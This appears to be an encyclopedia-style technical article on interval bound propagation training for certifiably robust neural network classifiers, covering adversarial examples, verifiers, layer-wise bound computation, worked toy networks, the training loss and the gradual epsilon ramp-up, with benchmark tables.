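# Interval bound propagation training for certifiably robust neural networks

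## What interval bound propagation training guarantees

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training is a method for training neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, so that a computer can afterwards prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. For each training image, the method computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron that hold for all the allowed changes to the image. It then adjusts the weights so that even the worst outputs within those limits favour the correct class. IBP is one of several methods known as certified training, which researchers developed because ordinary networks are known to make mistakes when an input changes slightly.

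An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the network misclassifies it. Such inputs are easy to make. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attackers mostly reuse the gradient methods that train networks, applying them to the input instead of the weights. Defences against one attack have tended to fail against later ones, so some researchers turned to proofs that hold against every attack within a stated limit.

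### The box and the worst loss inside it

In IBP training, the stated limit is almost always that each input coordinate may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. The allowed inputs around x form a box, the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so its box has 3,072 dimensions. With ε = 8/255, each colour value of each pixel may shift by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

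A classifier produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The margin against a wrong class is the true class's score minus that class's score. If every margin stays positive at every point of the box, no allowed change can alter the answer, and the input is safe. Training aims at this by minimizing, over the weights θ, the average over the training data of the worst loss in the box:

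min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in the box of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network, y is the true class and L is the cross-entropy loss. The loss depends only on the margins mᵢ: L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where the sum is over the wrong classes. The loss grows as any margin shrinks.

The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. Most networks in this field use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can have either sign within the box, so that it may be on or off. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding its smallest margin is routine. But 50 unstable neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ on/off patterns, about a quadrillion, and these networks have thousands of neurons or more. Finding the exact worst margin is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm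 that solves all cases quickly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the exact worst loss is just as hard to compute. Training would have to solve this problem for every image in every pass through the data, so it uses an estimate instead.

### Estimating from below and from above

Adversarial training estimates the worst loss in the box from below. It runs an attack on each training image, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains on the altered image. Starting from a random point in the box, PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. The point it reaches lies in the box, so the loss there can't exceed the worst loss, but it can be much lower. *On the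 Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two.

Certified training computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It replaces the set of outputs the network can reach with a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation, and finds the smallest value of each margin over that set. These values are never higher than the true minima, so the cross-entropy loss computed from them is never lower than the true worst-case loss. IBP uses the simplest relaxation, one interval per neuron.

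Suppose the smallest margin of a two-class network anywhere in the box around an image is 0.5, so the image is safe. PGD might find a point with margin 1.2, while IBP might guarantee only that the margin never falls below −0.8. The true worst-case loss is 0.47, but PGD gives 0.26 and IBP gives 1.17. PGD therefore underestimates the worst-case loss, while IBP overestimates it and cannot certify the image even though it is safe.

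The training method strongly affects how much can be proved about the finished network. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 2/255. It classified 88.23% of unchanged test images correctly and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could prove only 1.2% of the first 500 test images safe. De Palma trained a second network of the same design on a loss that includes IBP bounds, with the first network as its teacher. It classified 81.55% of unchanged images correctly and 70.71% under attack, and 64.4% were proved safe. Many of the images that could not be proved safe for the first network probably are safe, but the verifier could not prove it within the time limit.

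### Verifiers, and what they count

After training, a program called a verifier attempts the proof. One of the two kinds, the incomplete verifier, computes bounds from a relaxation. It is fast, but it returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. It never returns "verified" for a false claim. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) lists this property for both IBP and CROWN, a tighter method that encloses each neuron between two straight lines.

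A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. Most current ones use branch and bound. When the first bounds don't settle a case, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate subproblems, and computes tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every subproblem or found a counterexample. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially, so in practice complete verifiers run with a time limit and leave some images undecided.

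Neural network verification tools compete in a yearly contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that first place went to α,β-CROWN, which runs CROWN-style bounds inside branch and bound on graphics processors. The scoring reflects users' priorities, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues still describe verification as an open problem.

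Three numbers summarize a certifiably trained network. Standard accuracy, also called natural or clean accuracy, is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and a verifier has proved safe for every change within ε. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the verifier's name and time limit, because a stronger verifier can give a higher figure for the same network.

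Many papers also report adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that withstand a set of attacks. The share of inputs that are truly safe lies between the certified and adversarial accuracy, so the gap between them is the share left undecided. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports 64.41% certified and 67.69% adversarial accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, which leaves about 3.3% of the test images undecided.

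The usual tests are MNIST (handwritten digits) at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 of the pixel range, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. For each test, the table shows the certifiably trained network with the highest certified accuracy in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, next to an ordinary network of the same architecture. The benchmark used MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

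| Test | ε | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

On MNIST, training for the guarantee barely reduces standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowers standard accuracy by 37 points, and the verified error is still 64.59%. More careful tuning has since improved some of these results, by about two points on TinyImageNet in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments, but the pattern has held.

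### What a certificate leaves open

Each guarantee covers a single input. A certified accuracy of 64% describes a particular set of test images, and a new image needs its own run of the verifier. If the verifier finds no proof, the image has no guarantee, and the user often can't tell whether it is vulnerable or just hard to verify.

The guarantee also does not cover changes outside the box. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or shifting it by a pixel or two looks harmless to a person but can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Cullen and colleagues say guarantees of this type are unlikely to cover such geometric attacks.

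Cullen and colleagues mainly object that a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same throughout the box, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy on a test set counts only correct predictions because the true labels are available, but in use there are no labels to check against. The prediction may even be wrong because an attacker altered the image before the verifier received it, since the network's answer can also stay the same throughout a box centered on an adversarial example. In their extreme example, a classifier that assigns every input to the same class gets a certificate for every input, and none of the certificates is useful. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by marking out regions where a search would be wasted. This applies most to methods that report a separate safe radius for each input. With a single fixed ε, the attacker learns only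 whether the input is certified.

Many verifiers also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network in use rounds at every step. Its behavior can therefore differ slightly from what the verifier proved. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the contest's rules in 2026 because an output very close to the boundary between two classes can switch class depending on the software that runs the network.

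### Where the method came from

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use in neural network training. Sunaga (1958), in *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis*, proposed that numerical procedures use intervals instead of single real numbers. According to Anguelov and Markov (2018), in *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations*, Sunaga's paper grew out of a master's thesis and combined interval operations with directed rounding, so that a computed interval is certain to contain the true result. The paper soon reached the American numerical analyst George Forsythe and a doctoral student, Ramon Moore. Moore's 1962 dissertation and 1966 book *Interval Analysis* made the subject widely known.

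Interval methods also reached neural networks through abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for proving properties of computer programs by running them on sets of values. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, used it to certify existing networks. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, extended it to training by designing the abstract computation so that gradient descent could work on its result. They offered several kinds of set that trade precision against speed. The simplest, the box domain, uses one interval per neuron and is the same as interval bound propagation, as *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) notes.

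Other researchers were training for provable robustness at the same time, using tighter relaxations that took more computation. *Provable Defenses Against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) reported an MNIST network with a verified error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1. Most people would then have expected the tighter relaxations to work better. In October 2018, the DeepMind paper by Gowal and colleagues showed that plain interval bounds could outperform them, given a suitable loss and a slowly increasing perturbation radius.

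### Loose bounds, strong results

This result was surprising because interval bounds are among the loosest available. Interval arithmetic treats neurons as if they varied independently, even when they depend on the same input. If x lies between −1 and 1, it places x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. On an ordinary network the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything, and researchers prefer tighter bounds for certifying finished networks. One would expect tighter bounds to work better in training too, since they estimate the worst loss more closely.

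Mao and colleagues describe the box (interval) relaxation as the least precise but the most effective to train with. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, find that all current leading methods combine adversarial training with IBP. Unlike the 2018 approach, these methods mix a lower estimate of the worst-case loss, from adversarial training, with an upper estimate, from IBP. The mixture doesn't bound the worst-case loss in either direction, so the training loss proves nothing by itself and the certificate has to come entirely from a verifier run after training.

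An exception to this lead is CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where De Palma acknowledges that networks designed to limit how fast the output can change with the input do better than ReLU networks trained with IBP. Among ReLU networks, it is still puzzling that training with loose interval bounds works better than training with tighter relaxations. The two main explanations researchers have offered are that training reshapes the weights until the interval bounds are no longer so loose, and that tighter relaxations produce a discontinuous loss that is hard to minimize.

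## Computing the bounds through a network

IBP computes its intervals in one pass from the input to the output. At each layer, it takes a box containing the previous layer's values and computes a new box containing every output the layer can produce from it. At the end, it gives a lower bound on each margin. Gowal et al. set out these rules in 2018, and certified training still uses them. Kaulen et al. and Melis et al. restated them in 2026 without substantive changes.

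### The rules for each type of layer

A box has a center μ and a radius r, both vectors with one entry per neuron. The value of neuron i lies between μᵢ − rᵢ and μᵢ + rᵢ. At the input, μ is the image x and every entry of r is ε.

Some methods clip this starting box to the valid range of pixel values, as *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* does, so the interval for a pixel at 0 runs from 0 to ε. Many training programs also rescale the pixels before the first layer, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation. They must then divide ε by the same number, or the network trains for the wrong perturbation radius. Gowal and colleagues left some earlier results out of their main comparison because differences in image normalization had led to different values of ε.

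Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine, meaning that they compute Wz + b from their input z. Consider one output neuron with weights wⱼ. Its value is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. In both cases, moving input j from its center to that limit adds |wⱼ|rⱼ. The new box is therefore

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

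where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Taken one output neuron at a time, this interval is exact, because some point of the incoming box reaches each end. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, write the same rule in terms of the lower and upper limits, with the positive and negative weights in separate matrices. That form gives the same numbers but takes four matrix multiplications instead of two.

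The usual activation functions, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, never decrease as their input grows, so IBP finds the lower and upper bounds of the output by applying the function to the lower and upper bounds of the input. For ReLU, an interval from 1 to 3 stays the same, an interval from −3 to −1 becomes the single value 0, and an interval from −1 to 3, which belongs to an unstable neuron, becomes 0 to 3. IBP then converts the bounds back to a center and a radius for the next affine layer.

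After an unstable neuron, the center of the interval is no longer the value the network computes for the unchanged image. If the input interval to a ReLU runs from −1 to 1, its center is 0, and ReLU(0) is 0. But the output interval runs from 0 to 1, so its center is 0.5.

Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the neuron's standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned factor a and adds a learned shift. Once the mean and s are fixed, this is an affine map, so the interval's center goes through it like any other value and the radius is multiplied by |a|/s. Shi and colleagues compute the mean and s from the unperturbed images and apply them to both ends of the interval. This step can widen the intervals, but it adds no looseness of its own because it doesn't mix neurons.

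While preparing the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues found two faults in earlier implementations of batch normalization. Some split a large batch into parts to save memory and computed the mean and standard deviation of each part instead of the whole batch. Others used running averages from earlier batches for the attack and the robust loss but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss, so the network changed slightly within a single training step. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout.

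A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, as in h + g(h). IBP adds the two lower limits and the two upper limits, so the widths add up, as Shi and colleagues point out. The resulting bounds can be far too loose. If g(h) = −0.5h, the sum is 0.5h and its true radius is half that of h, but IBP gives 1.5 times the radius of h. According to *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, such errors can grow in deep residual networks until the numbers overflow before the program computes the loss.

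Each rule produces a box that contains every value the layer can take on the incoming box, so the final box contains every output the network can produce on the input box. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, note that a smaller input box never gives a larger output box, so a proof at one ε also covers every smaller ε. They also note that if the input box is a single point, IBP returns exactly the network's output.

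Rounding can break these properties too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that IBP as verifiers implement it is not sound for deployed networks in general. One difficulty is that the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order in which the terms are added, and the deployed network may use a different order from the verifier.

### What the computation costs

Each affine layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|, so propagating the bounds through the network takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch of MNIST training for a small network on a single GPU. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP training 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps 8.5 seconds. Training with the tighter relaxation of Eric Wong and colleagues took two minutes, even with a random projection to speed it up. Shi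 and colleagues measured a similar ratio between IBP and ordinary training for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, at 54.8 and 30.0 seconds per epoch.

Because IBP takes little computation, Gowal and colleagues could train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255. A complete verifier was too slow for a network of that size, so they used IBP as the verifier and obtained a certified accuracy of 6.13%. Standard accuracy was 15.96%, against 51.16% for the same network after ordinary training. Always guessing the same one of the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the certified accuracy is well above chance, but the network is a poor classifier.

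### What the intervals lose

IBP treats neurons as independent, and two small networks show when this matters. The input is (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, so x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Each network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and a margin of h₁ − h₂ + 1.5.

| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(2x₂) and ReLU(−2x₂) |
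| Centers before ReLU | 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 · 0 = 0 and −2 · 0 = 0 |
| Radius before ReLU, each neuron | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2 · 0.5 = 1 |
| Interval before ReLU, each neuron | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Interval after ReLU, each neuron | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Center of the margin | 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Radius of the margin | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| IBP interval for the margin | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

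The margin of both networks equals 2x₂ + 1.5 everywhere in the box, so its true range is 0.5 to 2.5 and the input is safe. IBP computes this range exactly for network B, which proves that the input is safe. For network A, IBP computes an interval that is twice as wide as the true range and extends below zero, so IBP can't prove safety.

The lower end of A's interval requires h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2 for the same input. But h₁ is 0 only at (0.5, −0.5), where h₂ is 1, and h₂ is 2 only at (1.5, −0.5), where h₁ is 1. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such values as "individually feasible but not jointly realizable".

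IBP also ignores a dependence in network B. Its box for the hidden neurons includes the point h₁ = h₂ = 1, which no input produces because 2x₂ and −2x₂ can't both be positive. The bound on the margin is still exact, because the worst margin in the box lies at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which the input x₂ = −0.5 produces. In general, the bound is exact if some input produces the corner of the box with the worst margin.

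Network A is harder for IBP than network B, although both of B's ReLU neurons are unstable and both of A's stay on throughout the box. A is therefore a linear function on the box, and a complete verifier would have no neurons to split. The looseness in A comes entirely from its two affine layers.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives the general formula for networks without activation functions. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. In network A, x₁ affects the margin along two paths, with weight +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂. These cancel, so x₁ has no effect on the margin. IBP takes absolute values before adding the paths, so x₁ contributes 2 · 0.5 = 1 to its radius. Both paths from x₂ have weight +1, so IBP computes the contribution of x₂ exactly.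 IBP bounds for two linear layers are exact only if, for every pair of input and output, no two paths have opposite signs. The theory of tightness builds on this condition.

The error from replacing a set with a box also accumulates across layers. A layer that rotates a square by 45 degrees leaves its size unchanged, but the upright box around the rotated square is about 1.41 times as wide as the original, and the next layer starts from that larger box. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) analyzes this "wrapping effect", which can make interval widths grow exponentially with depth relative to the true widths.

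### Weights matter as well as the function

Networks A and B compute the same margin in the box, but IBP proves only one of them safe. The looseness of interval bounds therefore depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. Baader and colleagues give an example of two networks that compute the same function, which equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP gives an output range of 0 to 1.5 for one network and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the other.

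They also prove that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and its interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum there. So if an ordinary network is accurate and truly robust with some margin to spare, another network exists that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify. The proof constructs this network from many small bumps on a fine grid. It doesn't show that the network has a practical size or that gradient descent can find it.

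Mirman, Baader and Vechev, three of the same researchers, later proved a limit on interval analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). They consider points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels. They prove that with only three such points, every ReLU network has at least one box that stops short of the boundary between two classes but that interval analysis cannot certify. A robust classifier with one hidden layer always exists for such data, so the limit comes from interval analysis and not from the task. The two theorems are compatible because the earlier one allows a tolerance δ in the bounds. Near a class boundary the network's output approaches zero, so even a small error can give a bound the wrong sign.

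Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. With boxes of radius α around each point, where α is at most 1, interval analysis can't prove robustness on 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up). At α = 0.5 that means nine points, even though the boxes are one unit apart. Both results show that choosing better weights can't always remove the looseness, but they don't rule out good interval bounds on image data at small ε, where classes may be much further apart than the boxes are wide.

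### Keeping some of the dependence

Instead of choosing better weights, one can record more information about each neuron than a single interval. Symbolic methods carry expressions in the input variables through the network rather than plain numbers, as *No Soundness in the Real World* explains. The hybrid zonotopes in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* work similarly, describing each neuron by a center, its own error, and a list of coefficients for errors it shares with other neurons.

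In network A, let x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. Then h₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and h₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. The e₁ terms cancel in the margin, leaving e₂ + 1.5, which ranges from exactly 0.5 to 2.5. Each neuron needs one coefficient for each shared error, so a CIFAR-10 image with one error per coordinate requires 3,072 coefficients per neuron. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* reduces this number by adding layers that merge some of the shared errors back into the neuron's own error, but this loses precision again. An ordinary box has no shared errors.

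### Merging the last layer with the margin

IBP can recover dependence in one place, between the class scores, with almost no extra computation. The scores of two classes depend on the same neurons in the last hidden layer. If the program bounds each score separately, it computes the worst margin as the true class's lowest score minus the rival's highest score, even when those two extremes require different values of the same neuron.

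Suppose the last hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the true class's score is h₁ + h₂, and the rival's score is h₁. The true score then lies between 0 and 2 and the rival's between 0 and 1, so bounding the scores separately puts the margin between −1 and 2. But the margin is h₁ + h₂ − h₁ = h₂, which lies between 0 and 1. The separate bounds are looser because they allow h₁ to be 0 in one score and 1 in the other.

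The remedy is to subtract the formulas before bounding them. If w and v are the last layer's weights for the true class and the rival, and b and c are the biases, the margin is (w − v)·h + b − c. This is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so by the usual rule its radius is |w − v|·r. Bounding the two scores separately gives a radius of (|w| + |v|)·r, which is never smaller. The two radii differ wherever a hidden neuron has weights of the same sign for both classes. Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer, because it removes the separate score bounds from the computation.

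They tested how merging affects training on MNIST at ε = 0.4, using 10 training runs for each setting and IBP as the verifier. The verifier always used the merged layer, so the differences come from training alone. For their smallest network, merging lowered the median verified error from 30.09% to 26.21% with a loss function from earlier work, and from 25.67% to 24.94% with cross-entropy. For their largest network with cross-entropy, merging lowered it only from 16.39% to 16.33%. They suggest that larger networks can adapt their weights to make the bounds tight without merging.

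Merging the margin computation into the last layer has since become standard. Both *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) define IBP on a network whose last layer outputs the margins. IBP then gives a lower bound on the margin for each wrong class, and the training loss uses these bounds in place of the ordinary margins.

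## The training loss and the gradual increase of the radius

IBP computes a lower bound on each margin. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues turned these bounds into a training loss and raised ε slowly from zero to its target. Later versions of IBP training change the details but still train on the bounds and increase ε gradually.

### From bounds to a loss

IBP training computes the cross-entropy loss from the worst scores the intervals allow, rather than from the scores of the unchanged image, as ordinary training does. The worst scores are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class.

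Suppose a three-class network gives an unchanged image the scores 3.5, 2.5 and −0.5, and the first class is the true one. IBP bounds these scores by the intervals [2, 5], [1, 4] and [−1, 0]. The worst case combines the lower bound for the true class with the upper bounds for the other two, which gives 2, 4 and 0. The true class's margins over the others fall from 1 and 4 to −2 and 2, so the loss rises from 0.33 to 2.14.

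With the margin computation merged into the last layer, the program skips the separate scores. It puts the lower bounds on the margins, written m̲ᵢ, straight into the cross-entropy formula:

IBP loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ᵢ))

Gowal and colleagues combined this with the ordinary loss:

training loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss)

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the loss is the ordinary training loss, and at κ = 0 it depends only on the worst-case margins. If ε = 0, the box is a single point, so the two losses are equal and κ has no effect.

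Unlike the IBP loss alone, the mixture can fall below the true worst-case loss, because the loss on the unchanged image is often much lower.

### Networks A and B in the loss

Networks A and B from the worked example on interval looseness compute the same margin. It is 1.5 on the unchanged input, so both have an ordinary loss of log(1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.20. At ε = 0.5, IBP gives a lower bound on the margin of −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Their IBP losses are about 0.97 and 0.47, and with κ = 1/2 their training losses are 0.59 and 0.34. IBP training therefore favors B's weights, while ordinary training favors neither.

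The gap between them opens gradually as ε grows:

| ε | Bound on A's margin | IBP loss of A | Bound on B's margin | IBP loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

B's bounds are exact, so its losses are also the true worst-case losses of both networks. Any loss A has above these values comes from its loose interval bounds.

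Each bound equals the center of the margin's interval minus its radius. Gradient descent can therefore lower the IBP loss by raising the center or shrinking the radius, and an equally small change in either has the same effect. The IBP loss, unlike the ordinary loss, has a gradient that would remove paths that cancel, like the two from x₁ in network A.

### Warm-up and ramp-up

Gowal and colleagues began each run with a warm-up of ordinary training, at κ = 1 and ε = 0. During the ramp-up, they linearly increased ε from 0 to its target and decreased κ from 1 to its final value, then kept both fixed for the rest of the run. They tried final κ values of 0.5 and 0 and used the better result.

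The table gives the lengths of these phases in training steps, where one step is one update of the weights. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the ImageNet photographs are reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data set | Epochs | Warm-up steps | Ramp-up steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| SVHN | 2,200 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
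| ImageNet | 160 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

On every dataset except MNIST, the ramp-up took half the training run. The optimizer was Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and was cut tenfold twice. Both cuts came after ε had reached its target, so the weights could still change quickly while the task was changing. Kaulen and colleagues also allow cuts only after the ramp-up.

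Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST with batches of 100 images and a single graphics processor. For CIFAR-10, they used batches of 1,600 images and 32 tensor processing units, Google's chips for machine learning. A shorter CIFAR-10 run of 350 epochs with batches of 50 reached a verified error of 71.70% at ε = 8/255, compared with 67.96% for the longer run.

More recent work usually replaces the linear increase with a smoothed ramp-up. In the version Kaulen and colleagues describe, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. This keeps ε very small at the beginning, when the bounds are loosest. Training runs are also far shorter now. Kaulen and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255, helped by changes to the initial weights and the loss that other researchers introduced after 2018.

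### What happens without the ramp-up

Gowal and colleagues tested the ramp-up on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a large radius that they chose to push IBP to its limit. Without the ramp-up, none of their networks trained, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. A network that answers "one" for every image gets this score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show a one, the most common digit. Such a network is perfectly stable under any change to the image, like the constant classifier in Cullen and colleagues' objection to certificates.

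Network A shows how the IBP loss can lead there. Training can multiply its margin by a factor c by scaling the weights and bias of the last layer. At ε = 0.5, the IBP bound is then −0.5c and the IBP loss is log(1 + exp(0.5c)). The loss falls as c shrinks, from 0.97 at c = 1 to 0.69 at c = 0, where both classes get the same score for every input. For network B the bound is 0.5c, so the loss falls as c grows. Scaling up the last layer therefore lowers the loss only when the bound is positive.

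In an untrained network at the full ε, most margin bounds are far below zero, so shrinking all the scores towards a constant is an easy way to lower the loss. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same score has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, while a network with a worst margin of −100 has a loss of at least 100. Gowal and colleagues say that the intermediate intervals can explode in larger networks, and give this as the main reason to schedule ε carefully.

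The ordinary loss can prevent this collapse, but not when the intervals are very wide. In the two-class example, let m be the margin on the unchanged image and −d the IBP bound, which is negative. If only c can change, the mixed loss is lowest at c = 0 whenever (1 − κ)d is at least κm. For network A at κ = 1/2, d is 0.5 and m is 1.5, so this condition fails and the best c is about 0.9. If the intervals are so wide that d is many times m, collapse lowers the mixed loss too. A small ε keeps d small, or keeps the bound positive, while the network learns to tell the classes apart. Each increase in ε then starts from weights that already give fairly narrow intervals.

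Training can also fail while the error on unchanged test images improves. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) reimplemented the 2018 method and trained a large network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255 with the original schedule. Its error on unchanged test images soon fell to about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs, meaning IBP could not certify a single image. Some delay is normal because the ramp-up in their CIFAR-10 schedule lasted 150 epochs, but the ramp-up alone doesn't account for it. When they kept the schedule and added a penalty on the interval widths in the hidden layers, the verified error fell steadily.

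They also trained a small network with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.4, raising ε 2.5 times faster than the 2018 schedule. Training failed to converge, and the interval widths in the hidden layers never stabilized. Possible signs of failure during a run are therefore an accuracy stuck at the share of the most common class, a verified error that stays at 100%, or hidden intervals that keep growing.

The ramp-up also matters outside image classification. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used IBP to train film review classifiers to withstand word substitutions. The table shows the share of 1,000 reviews that IBP certified for each of the three models tested when ε or κ stayed at its final value throughout training.

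| Model | Only ε fixed | Only κ fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model | 46.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| Second model | 67.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| Third model | 43.7% | 63.0% | 62.0% |

With both schedules, the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, reached 68.8%. Fixing ε lowered this by 22 points, and fixing κ raised it by one. The paper concludes that raising ε slowly is important and that changing κ gradually is slightly worse than keeping it fixed, although earlier experiments by the same researchers had suggested the opposite. The evidence for the ε schedule is therefore much stronger than for the κ schedule, at least on this task. Fixing ε did less harm here than on MNIST at ε = 0.4, where every network failed to train, so the importance of raising ε gradually depends on the task and the size of the allowed changes.

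### Choosing the final weight of the ordinary loss

The final value of κ matters more than how it is reached during training. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) reran the IBP method with the large network that Gowal and colleagues used and three settings of κ. They used IBP as the verifier. They trained at ε = 0.4 on MNIST and at 1.1 times the test radius on CIFAR-10.

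| Test | Measure | κ = 0 throughout | κ from 1 to 0 | κ from 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Standard accuracy | 96.55% | 97.26% | 97.88% |
| | Verified error | 9.76% | 8.73% | 8.47% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy | 61.46% | 60.78% | 66.23% |
| | Verified error | 55.21% | 55.19% | 58.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Standard accuracy | 40.59% | 41.57% | 50.99% |
| | Verified error | 71.22% | 70.81% | 72.68% |

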